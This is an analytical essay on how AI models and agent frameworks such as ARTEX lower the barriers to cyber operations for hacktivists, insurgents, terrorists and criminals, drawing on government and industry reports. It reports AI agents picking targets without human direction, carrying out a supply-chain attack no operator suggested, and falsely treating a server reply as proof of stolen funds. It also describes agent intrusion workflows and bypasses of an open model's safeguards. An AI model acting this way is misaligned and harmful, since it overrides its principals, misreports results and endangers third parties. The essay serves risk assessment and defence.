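# How the spread of AI hacking tools lowers the barriers to cyber operations for non-state groups

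## Non-state groups, cyber operations and the barriers to entry

A cyber operation is an attempt to spy on, disrupt, damage or mislead a target through computers and networks. Governments run the most elaborate ones, but non-state groups run them too. These groups are organisations or loose networks that are not part of a government, though a government may support them, direct them or pose as them. They include activists who knock a ministry's website offline for an afternoon, ransomware gangs with salaried staff, and armed movements such as Islamic State.

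Terrorists, insurgents and activists have long wanted to do more with cyber operations than they have managed. A serious operation takes skilled people, tools, servers, money and organisation. Each is a barrier to entry, something a group must have before it can run a given kind of operation. AI models now write attack code, search software for flaws and carry out parts of an intrusion on their own. How much this helps a group depends on which barriers were holding it back. Researchers call this help uplift, the difference between what someone can achieve with a tool and without it.

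Most of the evidence on AI-assisted attacks comes from cases involving criminals and hackers working for states. These cases show what the tools make possible, but they are weak evidence about terrorists or insurgents, who may not have the same skills or reasons to use the tools.

### Kinds of group

Hacktivists attack computer systems for a political cause, alone or in loosely organised groups. They want publicity, and *Threat Actors*, a CyberDefenders glossary for security trainees, counts headlines as success for them. They therefore need to hide their names and locations, but not the attack. Volunteers usually do the work, with little funding.

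Terrorist groups use violence, or the threat of it, to frighten a population. A cyber attack serves that end only if people notice it and know whom to fear. Terrorists' resources vary widely, even among those who act under the same group's name. In *Cyber Actors Defy Simple Labels*, the consultancy TorchStone Global advises analysts assessing a threat from Islamic State to specify which part of it they mean. A sympathiser acting alone lacks the training of the professional core, and the regional branches also differ in ability.

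Insurgents fight a government for control of a country or part of it, often for years. Intelligence is more useful to them than publicity, but only while the other side doesn't know it has leaked. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans are unarmed but have a similar aim, to overthrow the Lukashenko government. They disrupted Belarusian railway services that were carrying Russian military supplies towards Ukraine. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, the political scientist Max Smeets described them as perhaps the first "digital resistance movement", more centralised than hacktivists usually are. He also wondered whether such a small group could keep up the momentum it had in 2022.

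Criminals want money, and the successful ones have more of it than some state hacking units. Conti, a ransomware gang that Smeets studied, kept most of its people on a payroll and had a personnel department. Other gangs keep a small core and leave the break-ins to affiliates. A ransomware gang needs secrecy only until it delivers the ransom note, when the victim has to know what has happened.

### Proxies, volunteers and false flags

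Governments blur all of these categories, because some share aims with groups that they may or may not steer. Recorded Future's *Cyber on the Geopolitical Battlefield*, a security company's survey of countries beyond the "Big Four" cyber powers, attributes the largest volume of reported activity to "patriotic" hacktivists. The company could not say how closely governments coordinate with them, and thought it probably varies. Volunteers raise a different problem, because they need not live in the country they are fighting over. The Cyber Partisans' spokesperson lives in New York, and Smeets considers it an open question whether someone in the Netherlands or Spain should be allowed to join an attack on Belarusian infrastructure.

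A state can also invent a non-state group or pose as an existing one. On the evening of 8 April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and filled its social media pages with Islamic State propaganda. DW's *French TV channel hit by hackers claiming 'IS' ties* (2015) quotes the station's director calling the attack "unprecedented in the history of television" and puts the outage at 18 hours, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde* puts it at three. Gunmen had killed journalists at the magazine Charlie Hebdo months before, so the jihadist explanation seemed natural. Fox Business's *Official* later recalled that some journalists had described the hack as an unprecedented act of cyberterrorism.

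Doubts surfaced within weeks, and by June 2015 the magazine L'Express was reporting that French investigators suspected a Russian group posing as Islamic State loyalists. Three years later, the British government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* (2018) listed CyberCaliphate among the names it associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. France did not blame the GRU for the sabotage until April 2025, when its Foreign Ministry published *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). France had never before made such an accusation against the unit, according to the Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference*.

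An AP reporter found that the Russian hackers who attacked TV5Monde had also sent threats in Islamic State's name to five American military wives. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, it remains unknown why Russia would pose as Islamic State in France. A professional intelligence service had carried out the TV5Monde attack, which in 2015 looked like a leap in jihadist capability. Anyone who judged Islamic State's abilities by it would have been badly wrong. The same caution is due whenever an unknown group shows unusual skill.

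### The attack chain

The attackers who hit TV5Monde spent nearly eleven weeks preparing and did their damage in less than two hours. Security specialists call the whole sequence, from choosing a target to stealing data or causing damage, the attack chain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes its stages. Attackers first look for targets and for weaknesses in them. They then develop the means of attack, use it to get in, and keep their access until they have achieved their aim.

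*Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (msuiche, 2017) summarises the French cybersecurity agency's reconstruction of these stages at TV5Monde. The intruders got into a company machine on 23 January 2015, found that it gave them no way further in and left it. They returned in early February through a third party's account, and by 11 February they had given themselves administrator rights. From mid-February to late March they read the station's internal documentation, collected passwords and checked that each one still worked. On 8 April they sabotaged the broadcasting equipment's settings at 19:57, took over the website and social media accounts at 20:58, and at 21:48 began wiping the network devices, which turned the screens black.

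AI can help at each of these stages, though more at some than at others. The evidence is strongest for finding flaws and writing code. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not planted. Models also write malicious code and disguise it from security software. Smeets worries more about the last stage, when criminals exploit the files they have stolen. They used to steal gigabytes of files they could not read, often in a language they did not know, but a model can now pick out whatever would hurt the victim most. Smeets admitted on the podcast Hear This Idea that hard evidence of this is still missing.

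Carrying out a whole cyberattack is harder for an AI system than helping with one stage. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not reliably do so, because they issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. That judgement was soon out of date. By July the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was citing tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion from start to finish. It still struggled against a hardened network with active defenders, so the result is stronger evidence about attacks on poorly defended targets than on well-defended ones.

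### Models, agents and frameworks

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that plans steps, uses software tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal it has been given. An agent framework, also called a harness, is the software that connects the model to tools, to a memory of what it has already tried and sometimes to other agents. If a company wants to test its own network, a chatbot can describe how to do this, while an agent can run the scan, read the results and decide what to look at next.

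The same model can do much more inside a good framework. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk, and that analysts should assess the model, harness, tools and degree of autonomy together. Bengio and colleagues note a similar problem with developers' tests before release, since outsiders have reportedly used added software to draw stronger hacking abilities from some models than those tests had shown.

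Companies that run AI models on their own servers can watch for misuse and close an attacker's account. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users do with it, because anyone can download its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can use such models entirely offline. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine strong offensive capabilities to benign users.

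### Smeets's five barriers

The fullest account of what a cyber operation requires deals with states. In the book *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets asks why many governments have founded military cyber commands but few have used them. More than 40 states had such a command by then, but according to American University's *Book Review*, only seven had carried out operations meant to disrupt or destroy. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) groups the requirements into five categories: people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure.

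A cyber operation first needs people, only some of whom are hackers. Smeets lists developers, operators, testers, system administrators and analysts who look for flaws. His list also includes staff who register accounts and buy tools, strategists who connect an attack to a purpose, linguists, and specialists in the target's country and culture who can foresee how its employees will react. Some operations need a person on site. A Dutch mole posing as a mechanic helped the United States and Israel with Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges. A non-state group has little use for some roles, such as the lawyers who vet a Western military's every step, but it cannot so easily do without people who understand the target.

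An exploit takes advantage of a particular software flaw. The best-known kind, the zero-day, uses a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. Smeets thinks policymakers exaggerate the importance of zero-days, since attackers can often use a known flaw before the maker has fixed it or the victim has installed the fix. Makers of industrial control software, which runs physical processes such as pumping water, took 150 days on average to produce a fix.

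The toolset is the software that attackers use to break into a network, move around in it and cause an effect. Writing a tool can be easier than testing it, because one that works in the laboratory may run into unexpected conditions in a real network. Testing relies partly on infrastructure, which Smeets divides into two kinds. Attackers use control infrastructure, such as the servers that send instructions to compromised machines, during an operation and usually abandon it after a failure. Preparatory infrastructure lasts longer and includes databases of possible targets and practice networks known as cyber ranges.

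Knowledge and resources produce cyber capability only if an organisation brings them together and keeps skilled people at work. Smeets told Hear This Idea that hackers lose skills they do not use, and that commands allowed to act only in wartime struggle to train and keep staff. He sees close integration between a military and an intelligence service as a sign of real capability because it gives staff daily practice.

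He therefore gives people and organisation more weight than tools. He calls people the most important element and exploits "perhaps the least important component". An exploit may get an attacker into one system, but somebody still has to widen the access, avoid detection and decide what to do with it. Experienced operators also use the simplest method that will work, which is often a deceptive email.

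Incident data from Ukraine support his view of exploits, and even suggest that he overstated their importance. *Exploits Were Never the Point* (arunninghacker, 2026) summarises a conference paper by Volodymyr Styran and Denys Yashchuk, who examined 46 reports of Russian operations against Ukrainian targets and surveyed 25 professional penetration testers. In 35 per cent of the operations, the attackers succeeded without any software exploit. They never needed one to keep their access, control compromised machines or carry data out. Styran and Yashchuk would replace exploits with access in the list of basic elements, and treat exploits as one way of getting access, alongside stolen passwords, deceived employees and compromised suppliers. The data come from one war and one attacking state, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

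Smeets acknowledges, however, that WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging attacks on record, spread as widely as they did because they used capabilities leaked from American intelligence. Exploits are also where AI has advanced most visibly. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser by itself. If Smeets is right, easier access to exploits would not by itself remove the larger barriers.

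AI agents matter more to Smeets's argument if they replace labour. Sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, and CNAS (2025) argues that sufficiently capable AI could remove that bottleneck. Smeets said that AI able to do a mid-level engineer's job would change the nature of cyber operations, because anyone who can write code for a software company can also write malware.

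### Money and willingness

Several of the five elements require money. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. That is a small sum for a state and affordable for a ransomware gang, but a lot for a volunteer collective. Practice facilities cost far more. According to Smeets, many European cyber ranges cost a few million, while the US Army is investing about a billion in one. Criminals can fund new attacks with the proceeds of earlier ones, which hacktivists and insurgents can seldom do.

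A group that can carry out a cyberattack may still decide against it. Governments hold back because they doubt the returns or fear breaking the law, and non-state groups have their own reasons. The Cyber Partisans appeal to international law to justify their operations, which gives them a reason to avoid indiscriminate harm. A ransomware gang gains nothing from damage that nobody will pay to reverse. A terrorist group has to weigh months of hacking that might fail against an attack with a gun or a bomb.

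The difficulty of an attack also depends largely on how precise it has to be. Smeets compares two thieves. One sees a handbag in a parked car on a dark street and needs only a hammer to break the window. The other must take a handbag from one particular car while it is moving, at two in the afternoon, which requires a whole organisation. Groups with few skills and few scruples can choose whichever target their tools fit, and someone who has taken a single hacking course can manage an untargeted attack.

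The barriers are ranked below roughly by how much they limit a group working without AI. The ranking is an inference from Smeets's account of states, not a measurement.

| Operation | Barriers that bind hardest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS: flooding a website or network with traffic from many machines until it stops working | Infrastructure | The attacker needs many machines but little skill and no entry into the target |
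| Spearphishing: a deceptive message tailored to one person or a few | People | Someone has to know the victim, the language and the setting well enough to be believed |
| Espionage | People, organisation | The group must stay hidden for weeks or months and then make sense of what it takes |
| Covert influence: persuading an audience from behind false identities | People, organisation | The work needs fluent writers who know the audience and can keep many false identities consistent |
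| Industrial attack with a chosen physical effect | People, preparatory infrastructure, willingness | Hackers need engineers who know the plant and a realistic copy to test on, and the group must accept the risk of killing people |

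## How attack tools and AI models reach non-state groups

Few non-state groups build their own attack tools. Most use tools built by governments, criminal developers or technology companies. Specialists call this proliferation, the spread of a capability to people who could not have built it. Leaked exploits, rented services and downloaded AI models require different skills to use, and some lose their value much sooner than others.

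### Leaks of government tools

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. An attacker could use it to take over a machine across a network without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it.

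WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), used EternalBlue to reach more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries that May. It encrypted their files, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya, which followed in June, also used EternalBlue, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's GRU for NotPetya, so the two best-known users of the leak were states. Criminals also used the exploit, often to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Early in 2018 the security company Proofpoint described one mining network of more than half a million machines.

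The new owners of EternalBlue did not have to find the flaw or write a reliable exploit for it. They still had to build an attack around the exploit, and WannaCry's makers did this badly. A British researcher stopped the worm by registering a web address that it checked before encrypting anything, and victims paid only about $140,000 in ransom. Installing Microsoft's fix protected a machine from EternalBlue, but the mining networks were still finding victims almost a year after the company released the fix.

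### Published source code

Anyone with an attack program's source code can run and modify it. Three young Americans wrote Mirai in 2016. It searched the internet for cameras, routers and video recorders that still had their factory passwords, logged in and added them to a network for launching DDoS attacks. At the end of September, one of the three posted the code on a hacking forum, probably so that having it would no longer identify them as its creators. Three weeks later, other people used a Mirai network to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many Americans lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other services for hours. One person who later pleaded guilty to taking part was a minor at the time of the attack.

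Running a copy of Mirai took only modest technical knowledge, but improving it required programming skill. In November 2016 Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, used a version adapted to exploit a flaw in home routers and disrupted the connections of about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Such changes have kept the code useful long after the devices it first infected went out of use. Aisuru, a botnet behind some of the largest DDoS attacks of 2025, descends from Mirai.

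Criminals also lose control of their code. After the Conti gang declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, somebody leaked its internal chats and the source code of its ransomware. Within weeks, a hacktivist group called NB65 had modified the code and was using it against Russian organisations. NB65 evidently had people who could program and break into networks, but it got Conti's software without paying a staff like Conti's.

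### Criminal markets

Buyers of a criminal service need money more than skill. Webstresser, a website that carried out DDoS attacks for its customers, charged from €15 a month and had 136,000 registered users when police closed it in April 2018. Ransomware affiliates must do more themselves. Developers provide the software and the payment site, while affiliates break into victims' networks and give the developers part of the ransom, which was a fifth in LockBit's case. Affiliates who cannot break in themselves can buy working logins from people who specialise in obtaining them.

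The market serves buyers who want money and have little preference about which victims they take it from. A group that wants to spy on a particular ministry may find that no one is selling access to it. Police can make a service useless by seizing its servers, but its customers can usually move to a competitor.

Much more expensive tools reach criminals too, sometimes after several previous owners. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit for breaking into iPhones through three sets of users within a year. The kit combined 23 exploits into five complete attacks. In February 2025 Google's researchers captured parts of it in use by a surveillance company's customer. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code in Ukrainian websites and delivered it only to selected visitors. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put the kit on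 many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked vulnerable iPhones in any country and searched them for cryptocurrency wallets.

Google does not say whether the surveillance company's customer was a government. Help Net Security's *Coruna* (2026) quotes a co-founder of iVerify, a phone security company, who saw similarities between the kit and tools developed earlier by hackers affiliated with the US government. That resemblance is weak evidence of the kit's origin. Google could not establish how it passed between groups, but suspects an active market in second-hand exploits. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several attackers had adopted another set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword.

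Coruna was already old by the time the criminals had it. It worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, and Apple had fixed one of the main flaws in January 2024, almost two years before Google found the fake finance sites. But people who had not updated their phones were still worth attacking. The kit's developers had documented the exploits thoroughly, which must have made the kit easier for strangers to use. The criminals added their own software for stealing wallets and carelessly put a test version online, which exposed the developers' internal names for the exploits.

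AI agents are now for sale in the same places. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool on criminal forums, where discussion of AI agents had risen by 67 per cent. That increase is a poor measure of use, since forum members discuss and advertise many tools that do not work.

### Transfer by a sponsoring state

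A government that wants a group to succeed can give it tools, training, money or access to a target. There is little public evidence of such support, and most of it concerns money and access. In December 2025 American prosecutors said that the GRU had founded, funded and directed CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn, which presents itself as a hacktivist group. According to the indictment, the group used Russian state money to subscribe to DDoS-for-hire services, which anyone can buy. In 2022 Microsoft described a Lebanese hacking group, Polonium, that had attacked Israeli organisations. Microsoft thought that Iran's intelligence ministry might have given the group access to networks that Iranian hackers had already entered.

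A group given this kind of access does not need to break in, but it must still be able to navigate the network and use what it finds. The access also lasts only until the victim notices. A sponsor has good reason to keep its best exploits to itself, because a careless proxy could reveal them to defenders and lead investigators back to the sponsor. That may explain why most known cases involve money or access rather than advanced tools, although a government that did supply such tools would try to hide it.

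### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives the whole model and can keep it permanently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the developer can then no longer withdraw the model or improve the safeguards on copies already in circulation. Users can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it. AISI acknowledges that openness also has benefits, since a hospital or a security team can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can study how it works.

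The strongest models are closed, so the lag between closed and open models is roughly the time defenders have before an ability limited to monitored customers becomes available to everybody. AISI measured this lag by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases.

It first used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest suited a technically trained person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

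AISI also ran the models on longer attacks, including the simulated 32-step intrusion that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the later Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations. It is also unclear from the scores whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan.

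AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest measurement, which is slightly longer. It used the Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Earlier in 2026, Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. The methods differ too much to show whether the gap is still shrinking, but all three estimates are close to half a year.

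A half-year lag between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability when the best models improve suddenly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The closed models have improved since. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers should get less help. If the lag held, an open model would match this result by about the middle of 2027. But AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not predict whether open models would reproduce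 the recent jumps in ability.

GLM-5.3 suggests that non-state groups may be able to get advanced cyber capabilities from open models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. In their simulated tests, simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and Fleischer work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but other testers also rate GLM-5.3 highly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the security company Irregular's best recorded result for an open model.

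A model that completes an attack at least once in testing may still fail somebody who has only one chance at a target. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular, so a user who could not tell when this was happening might get caught or break something by mistake. The user also needs an agent framework and enough computing power to run the model. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models in the comparison. Even a volunteer group could afford many attempts at those prices.

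### Stolen access to commercial models

A group that wants a better model than it can download may steal access to a commercial one. Companies connect their software to these models with an API key, a string of characters that identifies the account to charge. A thief who obtains the key can use the model at the owner's expense and needs no special hardware. The provider's safeguards still apply, though, and the provider can see what the thief does with the account.

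Working keys to cloud services are easy to find. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found more than 9,000 working pairs of keys to Amazon's cloud services on the public internet. Such keys can also unlock the AI models that Amazon rents out, and thieves know this. For *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr left false cloud credentials on decoy machines. On 29 August a computer in Tokyo took 17 sets, and within ten seconds somebody was trying them on the cheapest model Amazon offered. One unidentified operator, apparently running a single script, took 53 sets in six days.

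Other thieves get their keys by tampering with software that AI developers install. In May 2026, the company behind LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting applications to models, accidentally published one of its own keys. It removed the file but never cancelled the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October, an attacker used the key to distribute a version of LiteLLM that stole users' credentials. Users downloaded the altered version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models the stolen accounts could access.

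AI agents now do some of the searching for exposed API keys. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes an operation that Amazon's threat intelligence team recorded on its decoy servers. The attackers used ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for security testing, to look for model keys in AI applications connected to the internet. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), an account of Amazon's findings from November 2026, warned that the agents would try any exposed gateway that held keys. A gateway is a program that passes requests to AI models, and it may hold the keys for a whole company. Because the evidence comes from decoys, it shows how the attackers worked but not how many real victims they had.

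An agent uses a model at every step, and somebody has to pay for that use. Bitsight found that the hacking tool Pogorelec describes ran on stolen keys. A thief can therefore use one victim's account to search for the next victim's key, so money is less of a barrier than the list prices of the best models suggest. The thief needs a continuing supply of keys, because an owner who notices an unexpected bill can cancel one in minutes. LiteLLM's key, however, stayed valid for about five months.

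Attackers also hijack the computers that AI runs on. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines break-ins at poorly protected AI systems, where the intruders collected credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Intruders might also use the hardware to run an open-weight model without a provider's supervision. Nobody has tied any of these break-ins to a terrorist or insurgent group, and most of the intruders remain unidentified.

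### Whether AI spreads differently

The argument for calling AI a new kind of proliferation is that a model stays useful to attackers after defenders fix a flaw. An exploit stops working on a machine once its owner installs the fix, but a model that can find flaws and write exploits can be used against another flaw, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. On this view, a release like GLM-5.3 does more lasting damage than a leak like EternalBlue.

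Older tools remain useful for longer after a patch than this contrast implies. EternalBlue did nearly all of its harm after Microsoft had patched the flaw, and criminals could still profit from Coruna when it was two years out of date. Google Threat Intelligence Group also warned that the people who acquired Coruna had learned advanced techniques they could combine with newly discovered flaws. Mirai's users have been doing something similar for a decade. In each case, however, a skilled person had to find or buy the new flaw and adapt the old tool to it. A capable model can do part of that work, so the main change is that a group needs less skilled labour to keep its tools up to date.

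Models lose value too, because a downloaded model's abilities stay roughly the same unless somebody improves it, while defenders can use newer models to find the same flaws first. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before any comparable model was open, and Fasano and colleagues say those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. Repairs take longer, and Smeets put the fix alone at 150 days for industrial control software, about as long as open models take to catch up. Defenders may therefore have little or no head start in protecting these systems, though they have a good one with phones that update themselves overnight.

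The events of autumn 2026 do not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. So many critical flaws were disclosed in October that some people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) linked the surge to AI and reconsidered his earlier views on open models. But he also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing software. A count of disclosed flaws includes both flaws that defenders fixed in time and flaws that attackers used, and it does not show whether the attackers had open models.

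AI may make more difference to which targets a group can choose. Groups with EternalBlue or Coruna could attack only people who used the affected software and had not updated it. This limit matters less to criminals, who can rob anyone vulnerable, than to a political group with a particular enemy. With a sufficiently capable model, a political group could choose its target first and then look for a way into that target's systems. Open models are not yet reliable enough for this, since GLM-5.3 failed ten of Irregular's 13 attacks on every attempt.

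## How AI agent frameworks carry out an intrusion

To break into a chosen target, an attacker has to decide where to look, run the tools, work out why an attempt failed and choose what to try next. Agent frameworks now automate much of this work, and several are free.

The best-documented framework is ARTEX. Its developer published it for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Criminals use many of the same methods, so the tool works for them too. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by the networking company Cisco's threat research team, Talos, describes how ARTEX divides the work. An operator enters a target and an objective, a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry out the tasks and add what they find to a shared record.

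### Planning

The operator states the objective in ordinary language, and the planner divides it into tasks. If the objective is to copy a company's customer records, the tasks might include finding the company's machines on the internet, identifying the software on each one and looking for the system that holds the records. Experienced attackers know this order of work from practice, but a beginner with the same tools may not know which to use first.

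ARTEX also turns each task into the exact commands a tool requires, so the operator does not have to learn them. According to the FBI's alert of 13 November 2026 (mostly reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning*, 2026), operators need to do very little after setting the objective.

ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that people still choose the targets, but at least one operator has handed part of that choice to an AI agent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent searched for vulnerable machines, obtained exploits for them and began attacks without human intervention. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes Unit 42's estimate that the agent did "hundreds of hours" of targeting analysis in minutes. The agent chose its targets indiscriminately, so a political group would have to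 tell it whom to attack and what would hurt them. Computer skills do not help much with those decisions.

### Dividing the work

Worker agents can work in parallel, so one might examine a company's website while another examines its mail system. ARTEX keeps the shared record as a graph that links each machine to the weaknesses the agents have found in it. If one agent finds a password on a forgotten test server, another can try it on the mail system. Human teams share findings by keeping notes and talking to each other, and they rely on someone to notice when two findings are related.

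The shared record also compensates for the limited amount of text that a language model can take in at a time. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet complete attacks reliably, partly because they lost track of their progress. With a record outside the model, an agent can continue from where another stopped.

This reduces the organisation a group needs as well as the number of people. The FBI said that small groups could now run simultaneous campaigns on a scale they could not manage before. A group that uses agents for routine work does not have to recruit, pay or trust as many people. Trust may matter most to a clandestine group, because any recruit could be an informer.

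The agents mostly use old tools. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, reports in *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* that the frameworks run familiar scanners and that very little of the network traffic is new. According to Cisco Talos, some frameworks use outside services, including maps of internet-connected machines, collections of leaked passwords and services that disguise the attacker's location. Someone presumably has to open and pay for those accounts. ARTEX does not include the usual software for controlling machines after a break-in, so operators who want it have to add their own.

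### Trying, failing and adjusting

An ordinary scanner only lists possible weaknesses. A person then has to discard the false alarms and investigate the rest, which takes experience and patience. TrustedSec considers the useful change to be that agents automate this follow-up. If a website rejects a request, an agent can read the reply, change the request and send it again. If the agent finds a file containing a password, it can check whether the password still works and what it gives access to.

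Investigators see the same behaviour in real attacks. The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) lists fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords among the signs of an agent at work. The FBI added that such attacks generally combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrator control. This is consistent with Styran and Yashchuk's data from Ukraine, where many Russian operations needed no software exploit. Attackers who work this way gain more from the cheap labour an agent provides than from a new exploit.

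Cheap labour from AI agents also makes it worthwhile to attack systems that few organisations use. TrustedSec explains that attackers have preferred flaws in widely used software because one exploit works against thousands of victims. An application that one organisation wrote for itself might take hours to examine, and any exploit found would be useless elsewhere. Many organisations have therefore left old or obscure systems untested without coming to harm. The FBI found ARTEX especially good at exploiting these neglected systems, including supplier portals, sales software and applications for employees. This could help a political group that has one particular enemy, since most large organisations have such systems.

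Persistence helps only if the model learns from the replies. TrustedSec warns that an agent can repeat a mistaken assumption or spend heavily on investigating a weakness that does not exist. The agent also needs a target it can reach and tools that suit the task, and the outcome depends on the model and the access the operator gives it. TrustedSec therefore argues that one can tell very little from a framework's name about how capable a particular attack will be.

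Accounts differ on how much the agents do after they break in. The FBI describes automation all the way to data theft. Cisco Talos has also seen frameworks automate the entire attack chain, but it lists moving through a network and picking out valuable data among likely future developments. Agents are probably less dependable at those later stages, where Smeets thought skilled people mattered most.

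### What operators still do

Researchers rarely see how people direct these agents, but ten ARTEX users set up the framework so badly that outsiders could read their entire databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. The security company Check Point studied these databases, and *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the results. After setting a goal, operators mostly checked on progress or asked whether the agents had broken into a target yet. Occasionally they changed the priorities.

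In one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, agents worked on 292 objectives without further instructions. They produced 400,791 messages, or nearly 1,400 per objective, and recorded 230 findings. Across the ten databases, Check Point saw agents exploit serious flaws and obtain exposed databases and passwords for cloud services.

Yet the cryptocurrency campaign earned its operator nothing. The agents sometimes took a server's reply that a request had succeeded as proof that they had stolen the money, when checking the wallet would have shown that they had not. Operators therefore still have to judge whether an attack has achieved its purpose, and some fail to do so. Stealing money may be an unusually strict test, however, because a group that wanted only to publish stolen files would have less left to do after the break-in.

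In another case, the agents found and carried out a supply-chain attack that no operator had suggested. Such attacks reach victims through a supplier they trust. The FBI describes what appears to be the same incident, in which agents used exposed cloud passwords to alter a system for distributing iPhone apps.

All ten operators had failed to secure their own tool, so they are probably not typical. More careful users may supervise their agents more closely and get better results.

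### Release and removal of ARTEX

A developer calling himself Autumn-27 published ARTEX in the summer of 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The FBI and Cisco Talos date the release to July, while *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August. The FBI traces malicious use back to at least August, so attackers began using the tool within weeks of either date. The FBI estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had marked it as a favourite within ten weeks.

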